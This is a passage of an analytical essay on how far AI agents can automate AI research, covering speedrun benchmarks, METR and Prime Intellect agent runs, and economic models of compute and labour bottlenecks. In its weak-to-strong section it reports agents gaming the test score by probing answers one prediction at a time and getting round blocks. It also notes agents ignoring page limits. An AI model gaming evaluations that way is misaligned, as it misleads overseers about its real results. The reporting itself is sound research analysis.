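When a single agent chooses the experiments, writes the code and decides when to stop, its taste can be judged only from the result. But a good result may also come from skilful programming or a very large number of attempts. Projects with a clear score are the easiest to assess, because there is less dispute about how good the result is.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

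The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100 chips and train until the model's prediction error on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. They may change the model's design, the training method and the code, and each new record builds on the last. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

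In April 2026 METR, with help from Claude Code, graded every record in the contest by how non-obvious the idea was and where it came from. METR names only one "breakthrough", Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training) that the developers of large models such as Kimi K2 later adopted. "Shallow" records include upgrading a software library or changing one setting. Shallow and moderate records together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas added a further factor of only about 1.5. Grouped by origin, ideas imported unchanged from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented during the contest 1.6 times.

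These figures understate the value of invention, because somebody had to invent the imported ideas too. Ready-made ideas also became scarcer. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rated none of the four records as deep, but noted that they look much like other recent records. Nobody has published how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them, so the four records are weak evidence of what agents can do alone.

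Agents had done badly on the same contest a year earlier. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next. Without hints, they recovered no more than 20% of the speed-up that people had achieved.

### What an agent's budget buys

METR (2026) proposed the "expenditure horizon" in July to compare agents with people. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

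METR first estimated how much it costs for people to cut training time by 1%. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records took 142 hours and cut training time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours spent on all recent records. The model had underestimated the hours for those six, so METR scaled its estimates up, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, METR rounds the cost to $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

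METR then ran six agents starting from record 78, giving each up to $10,000 for model use and chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1%, with an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%, with a horizon of $3,300. METR estimates that $10,000 of human labour would have produced a 4% improvement.

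The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR thinks the price it used may be too low because it leaves out much of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas.

The agents also used more than ten times as much experiment compute per contribution as people did. In most runs, chips accounted for $7,000–9,000 of a $10,000 budget, for gains that METR equates with one or two human contributions. The two contributors spent $3,000–4,000 each on chips for about 25 records between them, or roughly $300 per record. METR attributes the difference to its own set-up, which gave each agent 32 chips around the clock, and expects that a better one would cut the cost without raising the maximum speed-up much. This waste would displace other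 research at a laboratory with a queue of experiments, but it hardly matters at one with idle chips.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70% of them. His favourite was GPT-5.5's redesign of how training data reaches the chips, which the agent found by measuring where each step lost time. But he called most of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they were less likely than typical human contributions to help with other models. He would have rejected several tricks that only worked at the speedrun's exact finishing point.

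### Why two agents may not be worth two people

Running an agent ten times may not give ten times the benefit, even if it beats a person on a $2,000 budget. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while a robot works faster but reaches only the lowest ones.

If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

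λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

where h is the person's search effort and a is the robot's, each equal to spending multiplied by the rate at which that picker finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The robot's effort does not appear in the second term, so no amount of spending on robots brings the high apples down.

Suppose the tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 30. For each $1,000 spent, the person picks about 2% of all the remaining apples, while the robot picks about 18% of the remaining apples it can reach. Working alone, either would pick about 29 apples for $17,000, so the robot's expenditure horizon is $17,000. With another $17,000, the person would pick about 21 more apples, but the robot would pick only one more.

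In this example, it is best to stop the robot after spending about $6,750. By then it has picked 22 apples, and another dollar spent on the person would yield as much as another dollar spent on the robot. Having the person pick those 22 apples would have cost about $12,600, so the robot saves about $5,800, but the person picks no faster afterwards. Under this model, each new generation of agents produces a one-off jump in progress rather than a permanently higher rate, although frequent releases could make the jumps look like a smooth trend.

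The model also implies that an agent's horizon depends on who worked on the problem before. An agent will find many more improvements to make in code that only people have worked on than in code that another agent has already improved. METR's starting point already included at least one AI-generated record, which may have lowered the agents' results.

Cunningham and Shetty leave out experiment compute, people working with AI, and the ability to use earlier results to decide where to look next. Their estimate of what agents could achieve in March 2026 is also very rough. They put it at about a week of professional work in one part of their note and about a month in another.

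The fixed height limit is probably too strict for recent models. In METR's runs, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped improving early, but the newer models kept improving by similar amounts each time their spending doubled, up to thousands of dollars. With returns that diminish this quickly, people still have the advantage at large budgets. METR says agents' returns flatten sooner than people's on most tasks today, but this could change.

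### Newer models and old ideas

Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, tested agents on another track of the speedrun, where contestants try to train the model in as few steps as possible and can change only the optimizer and related settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs over two weeks in May. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. The agents relied heavily on methods that people were publishing at the time, and staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work.

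In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new. The agents proposed many ideas but could not get any of them to beat the baseline. They also made mistakes of experimental taste. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first tuning settings such as the learning rate, then abandoned it when it performed badly. They kept adding components to their recipes and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped.

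Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* followed in August 2026, with 153 runs by 18 models, including several that METR had not tested. The agents had no internet access and started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, while the best claimed human record was 2,600. The table shows the best run for six of the models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days of work | Share of gap to human record closed |
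|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over the following week, as its daily progress fell to about an eighth of the initial rate. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and extended the promising ones, so these figures reflect good attempts. Results vary a lot between runs, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect gave every model the same time, number of experiments or amount of output.

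None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and almost all the models found the same useful ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea didn't work. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments, removed components that no longer helped, and returned to failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 even tried pairs of changes that made training worse individually but improved it together. Experimental taste therefore seems to explain much of the gap between models.

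### Nine agents on a safety problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested agents on a problem with a score but no long public record to build on. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that a method closes. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels, and a method gets it to 65%, the score is 0.25.

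Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which chat replies people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in compute and model use.

The comparison makes the agents look better than they were. The researchers were tuning old methods rather than looking for new ones, and they put in far fewer hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever scored well on the test. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to block such tricks, but the agents found others.

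In tests on new data, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the other leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the result improved by half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspects it adapted the method poorly, but the method may also have depended on features of the small models and data on which the agents found it.

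The experiment also shows that people can help a group of agents by giving each one a different, loosely worded research direction. With these directions, the group progressed faster and reached a higher score. Agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions. Detailed ideas that Claude wrote in advance worked much worse, because many of them sounded sensible but failed in practice.

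Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest that trying diverse directions might substitute for taste. Agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so filtering ideas by the researchers' judgement would have discarded good ones. However, each training run in this experiment took less than two hours. A laboratory can try every direction when runs are that short, but it would have to choose among them if each test took a week on thousands of chips.

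### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions for which no score existed. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked agents to answer them in a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personalities that language models can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving a different kind of data. The original authors, who had spent months on these questions, graded the results.

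Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, and credits for chips. Its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. AI-written papers had previously passed blind review at a workshop and a major conference, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken chip environments without help, although 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors. The authors also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. The agents showed poor judgement later, in several ways that can be seen in the logs.

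- **Giving up on good ideas too early.** The agents tested ambitious hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the results were poor. In the study of tables, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours.
- **Concluding too much.** That agent then argued that no detector of the kind it had tried to build could exist. Viet Nguyen, the paper's original author who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
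- **Responding to criticism with caveats.** AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same reasons the authors later gave. The agents narrowed their claims and added qualifications, but neither started again with a different approach.
- **Wasting the budget.** In the personality study, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

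The agents also ignored instructions, including the page limit, which would have disqualified both papers. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look stronger. The agents mostly replaced attractive claims with honest but uninteresting negative findings.

Two cases can't show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers were co-authors of the evaluation, they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The team also discloses a possible bias, since several core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and it has released the reviews so that others can check its reading of the results. The bias would have to be large to lower a publishable paper's score to 1 out of 6, and the AI reviewers found many of the same faults.

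A more serious gap is that no person attempted the same questions in six days. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing, and good researchers under the same deadline might also have written up a weak negative result. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents did not use all the time they had. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

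### Scores, originality and set-up

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, attribute the contrast to how easily an agent can verify success. In the speedrun, an agent that makes a bad choice finds out within minutes and can try again. In the open-ended projects, the agent had to decide what would count as an answer. The AI reviewers provided feedback, but an agent can't tell from a long series of rejections which change would help. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar view after an agent improved a training program that he had tuned by hand for months. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he expects less progress on anything "softer" than such measurable tasks.

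The most direct support for this explanation is that models used compute much less efficiently in TasteVal's small test with hidden scores. But a score isn't always enough, since Prime Intellect's agents had one throughout the phase that required new ideas and still failed.

That failure and the absence of inventions in TasteVal both suggest that originality matters too. Inventing also takes people more effort. A language model estimated for METR that an invented speedrun improvement took about eight times as much human effort as an imported one, for the same gain. But a lack of original ideas doesn't explain the two rejected papers very well. The agents began with hypotheses like the experts', and the personality paper got its highest mark, 3 out of 4, for originality. The agents lacked the judgement to test those ideas fairly and to think of a better experiment when the first one failed.

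The set-up probably explains some of the difference. Opus 4.8 ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, and a bug forced it to restart 14 times in one project and five times in the other, losing context each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the study of tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a real dataset but spent its whole model budget in just over two days, mostly on switching between hypotheses, and again made no new contribution. So the failure was not specific to one model or program, though a set-up built for long research projects might do better.

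It is also hard to know how much of an agent's score is due to its set-up. Prime Intellect could tell its agents to keep beating the current best, and METR's software prompted agents to continue when they stopped too soon. A program can give such instructions automatically when progress is measured by a number. In an open-ended project, somebody has to notice that an agent has abandoned a promising idea after a poor test, which takes the judgement that the agent lacked.

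A laboratory could get around this by turning more of its questions into scored ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing the measures used to score them. But choosing a measure also takes taste, and a poor choice can cause serious problems when agents are good at raising scores. One of the leading methods from their agents scored well on small models but made no detectable difference in production.

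## Weighing faster research against more researchers and more compute

The agents in these projects mostly worked on one problem at a time and had enough chips for it. A large laboratory already has hundreds or thousands of people working in parallel and a queue of experiments waiting for chips. AI could make its researchers faster, add more researchers, or help them learn more from each experiment, and these three benefits differ greatly in value.

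### Faster researchers or more of them

Ten researchers rarely achieve ten times as much as one. Some of them test the same idea separately, all of them spend time keeping up with the others, and some steps cannot start until others finish. Forecasters often represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. With an illustrative exponent of 0.5, ten times as many copies of an AI researcher give only about 3.2 times the effective labour. Making every copy ten times as fast gives ten times the effective labour, because each step takes a tenth of the time.

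The difference matters most to a laboratory that is already large. If 1,000 researchers gain 1,000 AI colleagues of the same ability, effective labour rises by a factor of 1.4. To double it, the laboratory would need to add 3,000 AI colleagues or make its existing 1,000 researchers twice as fast. Adding 1,000 AI colleagues to a ten-person start-up would multiply its effective labour by ten.

Running a model faster usually takes more chips for the same amount of text. With the exponent of 0.5, doubling the speed is worthwhile only if it makes each copy less than four times as expensive. At four times the cost, the laboratory can afford only a quarter as many copies, which halves its effective labour and cancels the gain from speed.

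A fixed exponent probably overstates how much very large numbers of copies can do. It implies that a million copies do the work of 1,000 frictionless researchers and that a trillion do the work of a million. The economist Phil Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that people's ability to divide, coordinate and recombine the work may instead cap progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues also point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. Suppose a project has ten steps, each dependent on the one before, and no number of researchers can finish a step in less than a week. The project takes at least ten weeks however many copies join it, but copies that work ten times as fast could finish it in one.

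Copies of an AI model may coordinate better than people do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that the burden of communication grows with the square of a team's size. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to communicate, and a team of 100 has 4,950. The copies can read each other's notes far faster than people can, which would reduce this burden. But they may also duplicate more work. The nine agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment soon converged on a few approaches unless people gave them different directions to explore.

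### Waiting for experiments

Even a very fast researcher has to wait for results. Suppose a researcher takes 2 days to design an experiment and the chips take 5 days to run it. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the whole cycle takes 5.2 days instead of 7, which is only 1.35 times as fast. With instant design, it would still take 5 days, which is 1.4 times as fast.

This is a case of Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), a blog post that applies the law to science, gives the total speed-up as

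1 / (1 − f + f/S)

where f is the fraction of the work that AI can accelerate and S is how much faster that part becomes. In the example f is 2/7 and S is 10. However large S becomes, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − f).

The laboratory can shorten the wait for results by running fewer experiments at once and giving each one more chips. If it runs 50 at once and each takes five days, ten finish every day. Ten would still finish every day if it ran ten at once, each for one day on five times as many chips. With fast design, the cycle would then take 1.2 days, so each line of research could go through nearly six times as many rounds as with human designers and five-day experiments. With human designers, the new cycle would take three days, so fast designers gain more from this arrangement. In practice, a training run on five times the chips takes more than a fifth of the time, because the chips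 have to exchange data.

The longest waits are for the largest training runs, which Chan and colleagues estimate take three months or more. They note that companies can meanwhile keep improving a model they have already trained, but that nobody knows how much better this can make it.

A faster researcher could also use the same two days to do ten times as much thinking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions a counterpart to Amdahl's law, Gustafson's law, which applies when people use extra speed to attempt a bigger problem instead of finishing the same one sooner. Extra thinking helps if it reduces the number of experiments a project needs. Suppose a project takes ten of the original seven-day cycles, or 70 days. Designing the experiments instantly would cut this to 50 days, but choosing them well enough to need only five cycles would cut it to 35, even if everyone worked at the original speed.

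### The ceiling when compute is fixed

The waiting example treats the running time as fixed, although labour can partly replace compute. Engineers can make code run faster, find smaller experiments that answer the same question, or stop uninformative runs early. Economists describe such partial replacement with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute and L is effective labour, each scaled to equal 1 today. The weight α is compute's share of the influence on Y at today's levels. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily labour can replace compute.

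Suppose compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), this ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). An elasticity of 0.5 gives a ceiling of twice today's pace, and an elasticity of 0.8 gives 2^4, or 16 times. If the elasticity is 1 or higher, the pace has no ceiling. The table shows the pace for different amounts of effective labour, with equal weights and compute fixed.

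| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labour, elasticities from 0.8 to 1 give nearly the same result. A laboratory could therefore measure a large benefit from its first AI researchers and still know little about where that benefit will stop growing.

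The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.8, it falls from 16 to 2.4 if compute has a weight of 0.8, and rises to 625 if compute has a weight of 0.2. Knowing only the elasticity therefore leaves most of the question about bottlenecks unanswered.

In the scenario from Forethought's interviews, 30 copies replace each employee and work 30 times as fast. If those 30 copies contribute only as much as 30^0.5 employees working at the same speed, effective labour grows by a factor of about 164 instead of 900. With equal weights and fixed compute, the formula then gives progress about 2, 6 or 13 times as fast, depending only on whether the elasticity is 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The interviewed researchers' estimates of the overall pace varied about as widely, from 1.5 to 20 times, although their scenario allowed compute to keep growing.

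Automated researchers also run on chips. If they do all the labour, σ is 1, the weights are equal and N copies count as N^0.5, then progress is fastest when the laboratory uses a third of its chips to run researchers and two-thirds for experiments. These assumptions are illustrative, but under any similar ones the best number of copies is limited, even if each copy needs few chips.

#### How low the ceiling might be

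Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from estimates for the wider economy, which correspond to elasticities of about 0.45 to 0.87 and ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. It then gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research.

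The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could raise it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Over longer periods, businesses find new ways to use an abundant input, so the elasticity moves closer to 1. People may take years to reorganise a factory, but fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

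Forethought's most direct reason is that a ceiling below 10 seems implausible, given everything a laboratory could do with unlimited labour. It concludes that the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 or more. This reasoning is nearly circular, because nobody has seen a laboratory with unlimited labour. Some of the researchers interviewed for Forethought also expected much smaller gains. Forethought says that differences within its range matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But by its own formula, 1,000 times the labour makes progress about 10 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1.

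Another argument is that the number of experiments a laboratory can run depends on its algorithms as well as its chips. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. Critics reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms do not allow more of those. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. However, the number of researchers and the total amount of compute grew quickly over the same years, which could have hidden the effect of running fewer large experiments.

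### Where taste enters

Taste changes how much a laboratory learns from each experiment. If the CES formula gives the number of useful experiments' worth of work a laboratory completes at today's level of taste, and q is how much better than today it chooses and interprets them, then

progress = q × [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour doubles the speed of progress. If taste, q, also triples, progress is six times as fast on the same chips, and it keeps speeding up as long as q rises. Taste has no ceiling on its effect because it multiplies the whole result, whereas extra labour can only shrink one term inside the brackets towards zero.

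An alternative is to treat taste as saving only compute, so that q multiplies K inside the brackets. Tripling q would then make progress only 1.5 times as fast with today's staff, because labour would become the scarce input. With unlimited labour, tripling q would make progress six times as fast as today in both versions. In either version, a laboratory with plenty of AI labour and few chips gains the most from better taste.

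How an improvement in taste (q) compares with faster research depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.5, making everyone ten times as fast multiplies progress by 1.8, which is less than doubling q would. If it is 1, the same speed-up multiplies progress by 3.2, and q would have to more than triple to match it.

Better selection of experiments can raise q only so far. In the earlier example, a laboratory runs 100 experiments a month, and five lead to an improvement. Even perfect selection could raise the number of successes only to 100, a factor of 20. To raise q further, the researchers would have to find ideas that bring larger improvements, or design single experiments to answer several questions. Inventing better ideas does not have this limit, but in TasteVal neither the models nor the experts invented a new method.

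### A slow company, a normal one and an automated one

Chan and colleagues write that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. They think this suggests that much more or much faster labour could speed up progress substantially. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) develop the same idea in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which compares three imaginary companies in detail.

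| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a frontier company | Similar to a frontier company after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

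AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers run 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. All three companies have the same total compute. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore any advantage from running a single experiment for longer, and to assume the AI researchers are as varied in their thinking as people.

They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. AutomatedCorp's labour advantage over NormalCorp is similar to NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so they expect moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp to speed up progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of 20-fold. Anyone who believes that SlowCorp would progress far more slowly than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would gain little, has to explain why the two steps differ.

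Extra staff add less in a company that already has many, so Greenblatt and Lifland cut SlowCorp's workforce only fivefold but raise AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. This is equivalent to applying an exponent of 0.7 to the fivefold cut and 0.3 to the fiftyfold increase, so each changes effective labour by a factor of about 3. Combined with the fiftyfold change in speed, the total change is a factor of roughly 160 in each case.

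The CES formula gives one reason the steps might differ. The next table applies it to a 160-fold increase and a 160-fold decrease in labour, with equal weights at NormalCorp and no difference in staff quality.

| Elasticity of substitution | SlowCorp slower than NormalCorp by | AutomatedCorp faster than NormalCorp by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 27 times | 6 times |
| 1 | 13 times | 13 times |

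One can therefore consistently expect a disaster at SlowCorp and only a modest gain at AutomatedCorp. This requires believing that labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other, and that today's companies have roughly the right amounts of both.

Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this with the example of a wheat farmer, who would grow far less with 100 times less water but gain little from 100 times more on the same land. They doubt that AI research works this way, because its compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, without either labour or compute becoming useless. They also argue that companies cannot hire staff who think much faster, so there is no reason to expect human speed to be just enough.

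In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a reader objected that the history of compute is weaker evidence than this suggests. The largest training runs grew too, so researchers could never run many more experiments near the largest scale. If nobody had been allowed to run anything bigger than AlexNet, the extra chips might soon have stopped helping. One reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. This might mean using about 1,000 times less training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress by the reply's estimate. The reader agreed that this could be a sensible strategy.

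Lastly, Greenblatt and Lifland defend symmetry by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have just as much compute. To these aliens, human researchers would look like AutomatedCorp. If the aliens wrongly concluded that faster thinking would hardly help, people who conclude the same about AI could be wrong too.

The aliens could, however, find out that their situation was different. With the 160-fold gap and an elasticity of 0.8, 1% more labour would raise their progress by 0.78%, compared with 0.5% for a human company with equal weights, so they would see that an extra researcher helped them far more than extra chips. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that such experiments could settle the matter, but they doubt that reasoning about how research works could.

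Differences in taste also make the steps uneven. SlowCorp loses everyone above the median, including the people who would have set its direction. AutomatedCorp raises everyone else to the level of the best, but its best researchers are no better than NormalCorp's. If those few people already decide what NormalCorp works on, losing them would hurt progress more than raising everyone else to their level would help. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this and describe a fairer version, in which AutomatedCorp's best researchers would be far better than any human. They left it out because readers would find it harder to imagine.

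### When AI cannot speed up every step

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a forum post from April 2025, raises a different objection, which would apply even with unlimited chips. In the forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario, AI eventually speeds up research by a factor of 2,000. The post argues that this is possible only if AI accelerates nearly every part of the work, including collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing safety.

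The forecast already included a reply to a simpler version of this objection. Suppose that implementation takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to speed it up. By Amdahl's law, finishing the other half instantly would only double the speed of the work. But that limit applies to a fixed set of tasks. If AI also chose much better experiments, a laboratory would need fewer of them to make the same progress, so the rate of progress could more than double.

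The post replies that research involves too many different activities for good choices to make up for all of them. It gives an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and of little help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so even in the most favourable case the speed-up cannot exceed 100-fold. If all 200 activities were the same size, the last ten would make up 5% of the work and limit the speed-up to 20-fold. If AI also made the middle 40 only five times as fast, the limit would be about 11-fold.

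A commenter named Ryan answered that the example does not fit the forecast's later stages, which assume an AI that can do the whole job of the best human researcher. Such an AI would also be at least roughly as good as people at the last ten activities and would do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. As a comparison, he imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running 1,000 times as fast. Mathematics also involves many activities, but he expected that progress would be more than 1,000 times as fast because mathematicians need hardly any equipment.

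On this view, only compute can limit a fully capable AI researcher, and Ryan guessed that far better taste and perfect implementation could make the same compute more than 100 times as useful. The post's author agreed that he had misunderstood how broad the forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" was meant to be. But he still expected a long period in which AI would be so bad at some activities that running it faster or making more copies would not help. For example, if many fast AI researchers all chose bad experiments, people would still need to choose the experiments for them.

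The objection is therefore stronger for partly automated research than for fully automated research. Cunningham and colleagues give a "lack of taste" as an example of why AI might help with only some parts of research, leaving human labour as the bottleneck. In Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the overall effect depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A laboratory could have an extremely productive AI coder and still progress slowly if the coder does only a small share of the work.

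More capable AI and more efficient AI also affect this bottleneck differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats efficiency as getting more AI labour from the same chips, and capability as reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. By Amdahl's law, if people have to do 10% of the work at their usual speed, adding AI workers can make research at most ten times as fast. An AI that can take over half of that work raises the limit to 20 times. The model leaves out shortages of experiment compute, so the CES ceiling could still limit these gains.

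The post assumed that choosing experiments was an advanced skill that models would probably learn long after they could implement them. In TasteVal, the best models have already matched experts on small problems with clear scores. The rejected conference papers suggest that implementation still comes first on open-ended questions, where the agents implemented experiments well but chose them badly.

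### Taste has to be learned from experiments

Better research taste can overcome the compute ceiling only if taste can improve without more compute. One objection is that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, either their own or other people's, and experiments need compute. Taste also goes out of date. An intuition about small models may fail on larger ones, and a new training method makes some old lessons useless.

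On this account, researchers gain taste by running experiments and lose it as the field progresses. For example, if a researcher gains 10 units of taste a month from experiments and loses 5% of their total each month, their taste levels off at 200 units, where the loss equals the gain. If the field moves twice as fast and the monthly loss rises to 10%, their taste levels off at 100 units. A laboratory that speeds up its research without running more experiments could therefore end up with worse taste than before.

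More labour would do little to prevent this, because another thousand copies would have no new results to learn from. Thinking for longer helps, but probably less and less until new evidence arrives. The laboratory needs researchers who learn more from each experiment. Even this has diminishing returns if taste goes out of date only because the field moves on. If the number of experiments is fixed and progress is proportional to taste, a researcher who learned four times as much from each experiment would eventually have only twice the taste and make progress only twice as fast, because faster progress would also make old lessons obsolete sooner.

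AI systems have some advantages here. A person can closely study perhaps a few hundred experiments a year, while a model could train on the records of every experiment a company has run, including the failures. Every copy of the model would then share what it learned. Predicting results is also a convenient training task, because each finished experiment supplies the correct answer. Wen and colleagues showed with a fine-tuned system that a model can learn to predict results.

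But old records may give only a one-time boost if their lessons do not carry over to new methods. The models Mule and colleagues trained were much less accurate on later papers in other fields than on language tasks like those in their training data. A company that relied on such a model to save compute would have to keep running experiments in unfamiliar areas, including some the model predicted would fail, to find out where its predictions were no longer accurate.

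## Historical data on labour, compute and returns to research

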